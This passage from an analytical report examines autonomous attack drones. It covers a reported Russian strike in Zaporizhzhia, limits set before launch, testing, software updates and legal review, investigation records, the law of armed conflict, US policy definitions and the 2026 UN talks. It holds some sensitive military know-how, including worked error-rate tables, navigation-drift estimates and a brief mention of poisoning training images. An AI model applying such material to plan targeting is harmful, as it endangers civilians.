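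The target was probably the station's propane tanks. The Insider reported that the software had been trained on such tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. "Machines are making decisions to strike", Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the city's air-defence commander, told the newspaper.

This evidence is much stronger than in the other cases, mainly because of the code. The missing antennas and radio silence would also fit a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and Russia has flown Molniyas that way. Investigators would probably have noticed a cable spool, though the published summaries do not say whether they looked for one. Terrain pictures would also fit a drone that flies to fixed coordinates. A list of objects to attack fits both explanations much less well.

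Outsiders have been able to check only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Officials say they could read the computer from that attack as well as those from intact drones, but nobody has published the code or a log of the flight. The officials work for one side in the war, but they had good access to the evidence and had found Molniyas with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July.

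Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The city's defenders have put up about 240 miles (390 km) of netting and hung plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The defenders evidently believe Ukraine's account, but their precautions are not independent evidence for it.

Nobody has shown that the software had selected a target by the time the drone crashed. It may have recognised a tank and begun its final approach, or it may still have been following its programmed route. The title of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, links the choice of target to the deaths, though the two may have little to do with each other. The three people were not the target, and the drone killed them because it failed to avoid a building. That is a failure of flight control, and a drone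 flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building.

A pilot with live video might have seen the wall in time, or seen the people and turned away. A pilot might also have flown around the building and into the propane tanks, which could have killed more people.

### A particular petrol station or its vicinity

Accounts of the investigation disagree on how much the operators chose. The Insider says they directed the drone towards a "specific" petrol station. International Business Times says they sent it to the station's "general vicinity", and dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* says they programmed it to fly to the area. Meduza says an operator picks a target such as a petrol station and the drone then picks the final object there. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says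 the drone was initially targeting propane tanks, a description that does not establish who had chosen them.

If the operators chose that particular station, they decided before launch to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, and the software selected only which part of the station to hit. The attack would then resemble one by a one-way attack drone that flies to fixed coordinates, but with more precise aim at the end.

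If the operators chose only the vicinity, they left much more of the choice to the software. It might have attacked a tank at another station, behind a restaurant or in somebody's yard. A 1 km search radius covers 400 times the area of a 50-metre radius. The operators would have chosen a category and a neighbourhood, much as a Harpy's crew does. But a radar that matches a well-chosen list is almost certainly military, while most propane tanks in a city belong to civilians, so a narrow signature would not protect civilian property.

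The labels for the drone differ in the same way. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, uses the strongest term, "fully autonomous", while McAuliffe calls the attack "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area and software picked the final point. Both can be right if "fully autonomous" means that nobody could intervene after launch, but an old Shahed with fixed coordinates also meets that definition. If the term means that people had no part in choosing the target, no version of the events supports it. The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), goes further than any of them, stating that the drone independently selected and struck the petrol station, although the drone hit a building before reaching its target.

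The difference affects whom an investigator should question. For an attack on a chosen station, the investigator mainly has to ask who put it on the target list and why. For an attack on a neighbourhood, the investigator also has to ask who selected propane tanks as a category, who set the size of the search area, and what they knew about the other tanks inside it. The recovered computers may show which kind of attack it was, through the last point of the programmed route and any limit on how far the software could search from there. Ukrainian experts say that they can read the data, so they could probably resolve this by publishing those two settings.

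## Limits set before launch, testing and records

When no command can reach an aircraft, people control it only through what they decided before launch. They can limit where it searches, for how long and for what. These limits help only if the software enforces them and the facts they were based on are still true at the moment of attack.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes three kinds of control. People can control the weapon by restricting its targets, area, time and effects. They can control the environment by using the weapon where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon while it operates, and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues think nearly every attack needs a combination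 of all three. If jamming cuts off supervision, the other two have to be stricter.

### What a commander can fix

The larger the area and the longer the search, the less a commander can know about what the aircraft will meet. The US military faced this problem with LOCAAS, a munition it developed in the 1990s to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), LOCAAS could fly 70 miles (113 km), search 62 square miles (160 km²) and destroy anything that matched its stored target signatures. The munition passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in larger areas and on longer missions. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something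 to attack.

The US did field the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle by itself. Together they cover an area of about 460 by 150 metres and attack within seconds. LOCAAS's search area was roughly 2,300 times as large.

The target category should contain as few civilian objects as possible. Boulanin and colleagues consider it safest to limit the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. A bridge or a pickup truck may stop being a lawful target within hours, and a person's legal status can change even faster. Bode and Watts want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people (*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 2023). A commander can also mark places the aircraft must not attack, such as a known hospital.

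An expendable drone attacks only once, so the commander limits the number of attacks by limiting launches. Suppose ten drones search an area that holds three armoured vehicles. After three drones destroy the vehicles, the other seven keep searching, and the chance of a mistake grows the longer they search.

The commander also has to decide what happens if the drone finds nothing. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set place as options. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Work quotes it, a weapon that could not complete an engagement in time had to end it or ask an operator for further input. A drone without a link can't ask, so it has to end the engagement. Its users should check that the software does not accept poorer target matches as the battery runs down.

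An attacker often can't control the environment. Navies and air-defence units can declare a zone closed to civilian ships or aircraft. On land, armies have put fences and warning signs around minefields, but these protected civilians so poorly that a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. A force attacking enemy-held ground can't even put up a fence, so it can only choose a place that seems to be empty.

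### A ten-minute search

Suppose a drone without a link searches an area 2 km long and 1 km wide for ten minutes and attacks the first armoured vehicle its software finds. Another drone last filmed the area an hour before launch, and the flight there takes 12 minutes. The commander assumes that:

- every armoured vehicle in the area belongs to the enemy and is a lawful target;
- no civilians are close enough for the explosion to hurt them;
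- the software will not mistake something else for an armoured vehicle;
- the drone will stay inside the area.

These assumptions have to hold for up to 82 minutes after the area was last filmed. Halving the search time would shorten this period to 77 minutes, but filming the area again just before launch would shorten it to 22.

In an evacuated stretch of the front line, the assumptions are fairly safe, but each can still be wrong. The commander's own troops may have moved forward. An armoured personnel carrier may be serving as an ambulance, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender. A resident who refused to leave may be sheltering next to it.

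Now suppose the area includes a road along one of its long sides. Each hour, 120 civilian vehicles drive along it at 60 km/h. The enemy's armoured vehicles left before the drone arrived. The software checks every vehicle the drone comes across and misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 100 as armoured. The table shows the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle.

| Search | Civilian vehicles the drone meets | Chance of a wrong attack |
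|---|---|---|
| Evacuated area, 2 km², 10 minutes | one every ten hours | about 0.02% |
| Road inside the area, 2 km², 10 minutes | 24 | 21% |
| Same, but only 1 km of the road's length | 22 | 20% |
| Same as the second row, but 5 minutes | 14 | 13% |
| 1 km of the road's length and 5 minutes | 12 | 11% |
| Road 300 m outside the area, 2 km², 10 minutes | 1, which turns off the road | 1% |

Halving the area barely helps if the same traffic still passes through the remaining half. Cutting the time helps more, but the commander gains most by moving the area away from the road, even if the area stays the same size.

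That last gain depends on navigation. Without satellite positioning, a heading error of 1° would put the drone about 350 metres off course after 20 km, enough to bring the road back inside its search area.

The limits protect bystanders even less if the drone finds a real target. Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle is parked at the roadside, and the explosion endangers any car within 30 metres along the road in either direction. With this traffic, there is an 11% chance that at least one car is on that stretch at the moment of impact, whether the search lasts five minutes or ten. The commander could forbid attacks within 100 metres of the road, but that would let the vehicle escape. An operator with a working link could wait for a gap in the traffic.

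Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise an autonomous weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings. They hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers everything in the area that fits the target category. The commander therefore has to judge the whole area and the whole search in advance. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argues instead that once a person has deliberately started a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it unsupervised within its limits. He adds that supervising the CBU-105 would take 40 operators, one for each munition. But the CBU-105's munitions attack within seconds of release, which leaves little time for the situation to change. His argument is much weaker for the drone in the example, which may attack 22 minutes after launch.

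### What testing has to show

The 1% error rate in the example is an assumption, and a commander would need tests to support it. To be 95% confident that the software misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 100, testers have to show it about 300 different civilian vehicles without an error. That result covers only the conditions of the test. Repeating the test for day, dusk, night, fog and snow takes about 1,500 vehicles, and testing for an error rate below one in 1,000 takes ten times as many.

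Test results from one theatre may not hold in another. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that developers had trained the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system on Middle Eastern scenes, and that it was of little use in Ukraine until they added satellite images from there. ARI also warns that an enemy could tamper with the training images so that the software makes particular mistakes. Testers are more likely to notice such tampering if they collect their own test images instead of setting aside some of the developer's.

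Tests should cover more than recognition. Testers should cut the link at different points in the flight, block satellite positioning and let the search time run out, then check whether the drone stays in its area and breaks off when it should. The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and for weapons that finish their attacks within the time and area their commanders intend. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the revision no longer requires these measures to "ensure" such results, only to "provide sufficient confidence" in them. The new wording is more realistic, because no finite test can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but it is also easier to satisfy unless someone defines "sufficient" with a number. The wording may have changed again, because a presidential memorandum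 of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a repost of a Bloomberg story.

The users need testing too. After an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. According to ARI, this failed when a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system attacked automatically. He either did not know it would or forgot under pressure. Boulanin and colleagues recommend user trials before a weapon enters service. For a drone without a link, a trial should check whether soldiers can set the right area, understand what each category includes, and predict what the drone will do when it finds nothing.

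### Software updates and legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues want legal reviewers involved from the design stage, when they can still ask for an adjustable search area or an abort command. But the reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) describes the limits that existing law sets on such weapons as partly disputed and partly underexplored.

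Frequent updates make testing and legal review harder. A version retrained to keep up with enemy camouflage may recognise more tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks, so the old test results no longer apply. If a legal review takes three months and a new version comes out every two weeks, soldiers are six versions ahead by the time the review ends. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that armed forces are used to writing rules for a piece of equipment, buying it and then maintaining it. They did not plan for equipment that gains a new ability from an update a week later. Updates may come even faster as programmers use AI to write code. Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that these procedures took effect in September 2026.

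The cost of testing and review is also a problem for cheap drones. Suppose a full round costs $500,000 and an army buys 10,000 drones a year at $450 each. One round a year adds $50 to the cost of each drone, and twelve rounds add $600, which is more than the drone's purchase price.

An army could avoid most of this by sorting updates according to what they change. A correction to the battery display needs no legal review. An update to the recognition network could go through an automatic test on a fixed library of images, which may take hours instead of months. It would reach the front only if it made no more mistakes than the previous version. Testers would have to keep the library secret from the developers and add new scenes to it. A new target category, a larger search area or a change in what the drone does without a link should go back to the lawyers.

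Bode and Watts would ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions because its results are hard to predict and explain. A ban would make testing much easier. The Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, could probably comply, but nearly all drones that pick targets from camera images would not.

### ARI's proposals and the objections

In April 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require developers of military AI to prove that their systems are reliable before winning a contract. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document listing its training data and the gaps in it, the conditions in which it passed its tests, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. A card for the drone in the example might list it as suitable for use against armoured vehicles in open country by day, but not in snow or on roads with civilian traffic. A commander could then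 limit a search to the conditions in which the drone had been tested.

ARI also wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notify Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must respond sooner. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. At least one of the studies it cites tested car drivers in a laboratory. A drone without a link can't give an operator five seconds to decide, so each use would presumably need a waiver, and the rule would change little if commanders could get waivers easily.

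The main objections are cost and speed. A small company that sells cheap drones may be unable to pay for certification, which would favour large contractors. Certification before a contract is also poorly suited to these drones because they keep changing afterwards. The Pentagon's leadership is pressing for faster adoption of AI, at "wartime speed". Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, which first reported the change, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ARI answers that if lawmakers wait until an army depends on a system, they will find it much harder to impose new conditions.

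Testers write the model card long before any attack, so the need for speed is a poor reason to skip it. Speed is a stronger objection to repeating the whole process after every update.

### What records can establish

Suppose the drone in the example destroys a farmer's tractor. Work argues that commanders must investigate any unintended attack on civilians, and he lists bad design, poor testing, operator error, wrong intelligence and enemy hacking among the possible causes. Investigators need several kinds of record to tell these causes apart.

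| Question | Record | Where to find it after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| What limits did people set, and who approved them? | Mission file | Launch unit |
| What did they know about the area? | Earlier video, maps, messages | Headquarters |
| Which software was on the drone? | Register of updates | Launch unit or manufacturer |
| What did the operator see before the link failed? | Recorded video | Control station |
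| What did the software detect, and where was the drone? | Onboard log | On the drone, if it survives |
| What did the drone hit? | Video from a second drone, wreckage | Observing unit, place of impact |

Operator video can show whether the tractor was recognisable on the screen and when the picture ended, but not what the software did afterwards. An onboard log could show that the software labelled the tractor an armoured vehicle in the seventh minute, with 80% confidence, while the drone was inside its area. It would not show why the network produced that label, or whether the commander should have known that people were farming there.

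Expendable drones often leave no log because the explosion destroys the memory chip. A casing strong enough to protect the chip would leave less weight for the battery or warhead. A drone without a link can't transmit its log before impact, and whatever survives usually lies on the enemy's side of the front. Armies also have reason to encrypt or erase the data because the enemy may read it, as Ukrainian experts did with the computer they recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

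But most of the records in the table don't depend on the drone surviving. If an army doesn't produce the mission file, it has lost it, withheld it or never made one. If the file shows that the search area included a busy road, investigators can question the commander who approved it without knowing what the software detected. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack bear the legal duties in it, and that care taken earlier by designers is no substitute for meeting those duties.

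The missing log matters more if the commander drew the area carefully. The drone may have drifted out of it, or the software may have made an error that the manufacturer knew about. Mako asks whether responsibility in such cases lies with the engineers, the company, the commander or the state. Without a log, each can blame another, and investigators may be unable to prove any of them wrong. Outsiders know even less, and Bode and Watts found that public information was too limited to establish how much control operators of loitering munitions really have. They urged states to publish more about that control, including how they train operators.

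Missing records also prevent an army from learning how often its drones go wrong. If a unit launches 100 drones without links and finds out what happened to only 30, it can't calculate an error rate for all 100, because those 30 are probably the ones that hit targets someone thought worth filming. The unit could send a camera drone to follow a random tenth of launches and count the wrong attacks as well as the hits.

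## What national policy and international law require of the operator

Hitting a farmer's tractor by mistake does not in itself break the law of armed conflict. Whether the attack was lawful depends mainly on what the people behind it knew or could have found out, and on the care they took. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but the United States accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

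### Duties in attack

Under the rule of *distinction*, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. An attacker in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one.

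*Proportionality* forbids an attack that is likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

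The duty to cancel an attack is hardest to apply when the operator can't abort. The Protocol does not specify who must cancel, so the duty presumably falls on anyone who learns of the problem and can still stop the attack. A pilot who loses the command link three seconds before impact and then sees a child can't stop the attack and is not legally required to. The operator of a second drone who sees the child earlier should warn the pilot while the link still works.

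The duty to choose suitable weapons applies before launch. Suppose a commander has two drones that would destroy a truck equally well, but only one has an abort command that works in the target area. If civilians might turn up, the commander should send the one with the working abort command. If jamming would block both links, the commander has to compare an attack nobody can call off with waiting, using another weapon or not attacking. A unit whose drones regularly lose their links near the ground can't count on an abort when it makes this comparison.

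If the operator has no abort command, verification and proportionality must also rest on facts that will still hold at impact. This is fairly easy for a bridge or an ammunition depot. It is much harder for a truck, and hardest when nobody knows which truck the drone will hit.

### When someone has to verify the target

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can complete these duties at launch. Boulanin and colleagues expect the commander to assess the whole search in advance. In a working paper, Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and singling out the particular target. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, so it cannot be completed until someone or something has identified that target. On this view, nobody can complete the duty when activating a weapon that chooses its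 own target.

This disagreement can change whether an attack is permitted. Suppose a drone searches for an armoured vehicle that is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Nobody lives near nine of them, but at the tenth the explosion would kill five people in a house. The commander expects an average of 0.5 civilian deaths and might accept that, but would not accept five. An assessment made only at launch would permit the attack, while one made after the drone finds the vehicle would rule it out one time in ten. Without a link to the drone, nobody could act on the later assessment.

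The commander could remove most of the difference by putting the area around the house off limits. This works only if the commander knows that people live there and the drone navigates accurately. Some autonomous weapons could still be lawful under Sari's argument, but software may end up doing part of the verification. A commander then needs evidence that the software can do this, which is hard to get if the camera can't tell a fighter from a man who has surrendered.

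### The American definitions

US Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. The definitions below come from the January 2023 edition. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update, due by September, that may change them.

- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon does the same, but its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
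- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, and steer itself to the one the operator selects. The definition also covers homing missiles that lock on after launch, if their users take steps to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the selected target. The 2012 edition of the directive stated that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft must not pick a new target when it loses its communications link.

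The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend a local area against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no autonomous mode, so a manufacturer can't avoid the review by delivering a weapon with its search mode switched off.

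All these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive sets no minimum level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that exercising judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. The standard can therefore apply to very different systems, but it is also hard to fail, because an army can call almost any considered launch decision appropriate.

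### Four cases

The UN expert group's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, adopted in September 2026, makes a similar distinction. The last column of the table uses the interpretation the group's chair put on record.

| Case | US directive | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone under manual control | Probably outside it, as a munition that an operator guides by hand | Outside; a person selects the target and steers |
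| Target lock, then a lost link | Semi-autonomous, if the software follows only the marked object | Probably outside; the pilot chose the specific target |
| Search for a category of target in a set area | Autonomous, or operator-supervised if someone can end the attack | Inside |
| Flight to coordinates set before launch | Semi-autonomous at most; people chose the target | Outside, if the aircraft cannot select targets itself |

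In the second and fourth cases, nobody may be able to stop the attack, yet neither weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon's category depends on who chose the target and is a poor guide to whether anyone can correct that choice. An official can therefore accurately call a drone semi-autonomous even if its pilot locked on with an unclear picture and lost the link a second later.

A small change in software can also move a weapon from one row to another. A drone that loses the truck its pilot marked and then accepts any similar truck belongs in the third row. Likewise, the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike described earlier was within the UN characterisation if Russian operators chose only propane tanks somewhere in the neighbourhood, but may have been outside it if they chose that particular petrol station.

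### What the UN experts adopted

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Just Security describes provisions being dropped late on the final night of talks, after much discussion, because delegates can't agree.

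That happened again in 2026. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it separately from the drafts of 7 July and 3 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript and not an official record, covers a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption. There, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

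A CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The adopted definition keeps these three functions. Hours before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The weapon's intended purpose does not matter. The definition could therefore cover a drone with an unused search mode, although the chair did not discuss that case.

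He also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" applies only if the people who plan or carry out the attack have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterisation. A column of trucks that a reconnaissance crew has been following could be a specific group, whereas "all trucks in this valley" would be only a class.

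Several states thought the exception was too broad. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the farther it flies, and supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair's explanation contains no time limit, so the exception would cover both a missile that reaches its target in ten seconds and a drone that chases a truck for 90 seconds, although much more can change around the truck in that time.

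The elements require both human judgement and human control, to ensure that users comply with the law of armed conflict. The difference matters because someone can exercise judgement before launch and have no control afterwards. Italy said that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", which could include setting limits in advance. The chair said the text specifies how people exercise judgement and control, but Panama regretted that practical guidance on this had been lost. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on the human role.

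The group may have cut or weakened one safeguard on the evening it adopted the report. A few hours before adoption, Turkey commented on a provision about autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Such a limit would be among the most useful safeguards for a drone without a link, because it would stop the software from widening its search when it finds nothing.

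The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to another transcript in the same United Nations series, the chair reported on 3 September that some delegations did not accept these as agreed legal terms. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it. His later summary describes a requirement that the use and expected effects of the weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". A manufacturer could meet this with a good manual and test results, even if the commander had not read them.

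The chair also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that already exist. The United States said the group had also run out of time to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. These elements therefore leave open one of the most pressing legal problems for an army that retrains its recognition software every two weeks, which is when it must repeat the review.

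None of this creates a new duty for a pilot. Panama and Turkey stated that the elements are not binding, and the existing law of armed conflict applies with or without them.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states then had to decide what to do with the elements. In 2025 the UN General Assembly had called on them to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, more than 70 states had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on that basis, including 66 CCW members. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument.

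The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument "by consensus", so the work should finish in 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

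Other accounts of the UN talks were harsher. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russia's objections. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States also opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

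The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group only had to formulate elements of an instrument. But because the group still decides by consensus, any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and additional protocols. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without Russia and the United States could be stricter, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons.

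### What each side wants, and why

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire or misuse them.

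For other autonomous weapons, it would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon that attacks the bus after the soldiers leave would kill civilians, while a tank is much less likely to lose its military character between launch and impact. Earlier drafts of the UN elements contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

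These rules would forbid the reported autonomous attack on soldiers near Chasiv Yar, and also a search for propane tanks, but would still allow the Harpy to attack military radars. Drones could no longer search by category for the ordinary cars, trucks and motorcycles that soldiers near the front often use, which would be a considerable military disadvantage. The rules restrict such searches because civilians use the same vehicles. The other precautions would still apply to permitted targets, since an armoured vehicle may be carrying wounded soldiers.

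Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that the technology is developing too fast for more open-ended discussion. Switzerland also wants binding rules but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. Common rules could settle whether an operator may ever let an aircraft search without a link, which now depends largely on national policy.

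The United States argued in September, according to the United Nations transcript, that experts still have to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons. It proposed more meetings each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this would help commanders. For example, an agreement on when a software update needs legal review would be more useful to them than another general statement about human control. But voluntary exchanges would give other states no way to insist on information about a particular strike.

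**Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions, saying that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. Better guidance can keep a drone from hitting the wrong house, but this supports accurate steering and only sometimes supports letting software choose the target. Russia also calls human control important but leaves its form to each state. That would make it very hard for an outsider to show that an attack lacked human control, because the attacker could count the decision to launch as control.

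**Turkey**, whose companies make the Kargu-2 and the Bayraktar TB2, accepted the UN elements with many reservations. It holds that they create no new legal standard, do not require constant direct control, and should not become the basis of a binding treaty. It also wants to protect research, industry and proprietary source code. Turkey read the provision on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, such as navigation and self-protection. If those functions also include choosing a target, this reading would permit a category search.

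**Ukraine's** position is harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly interviews and news reports. According to Glavcom, the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. This seems to conflict with the guidance systems that Ukrainian drones use every day, but the two are compatible if "full autonomy" means that software selects the target. Software could then still steer towards a target that a pilot has marked. Fedorov's description of interceptors, in which the operator selects the target and orders the strike, fits this reading.

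His account of the tests in Crimea fits the policy less well, because he said the system there selected its own targets. Officials may treat a test as an exception, or the policy may have changed. The Octopus interceptor reportedly needs no approval for each attack, which suggests that Ukraine also applies a looser rule to air defence. Ukraine could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a directive with definitions like the American ones, even if it kept the technical details secret.

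### Control or command

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Most versions require someone to understand the attack, have time to think about it and be able to affect it. The UN chair's summary refers to control and human judgement but doesn't use the word "meaningful". A side event during the expert group's last session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command as the alternative, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and the machines work out the rest. It suits swarms better, and it may also protect civilians better than poor control does. A commander who spends an hour confirming that an area is empty has probably made a better decision than an operator who approves 250 targets at two seconds each.

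Military command relies on subordinates who can act on new facts. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and ten minutes later the enemy unit surrenders by radio. The commander has to stop the attack. Soldiers might receive a new order. If they didn't, they would probably see the white flags, and they have their own legal duty not to attack people who have surrendered. Drones without a communications link can't receive the order and have no legal duties, so they will attack unless their software can recognise a surrender.

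Command would offer similar protection only if the commander could recall the drones or had set limits tight enough that such a change was unlikely before they finished. With a recall order, the commander controls the group but not each aircraft. With limits alone, the protection depends on what the commander knew at launch and how long the drones keep flying.

Command is therefore a reasonable standard for how drones fly, divide up an area and avoid each other, and for air defence in closed airspace. For attacks on the ground where civilians may be present, control is the safer standard because it requires a person to judge the particular target. The pilot does not necessarily have to steer until impact. A pilot who clearly recognises a truck, checks its surroundings and locks on a few seconds before impact has met most of the standard, even if the link then fails. If the pilot instead locks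 onto a grey smudge from a kilometre away, meeting as much of the standard depends on the picture becoming clear while there is still time to call off the attack.
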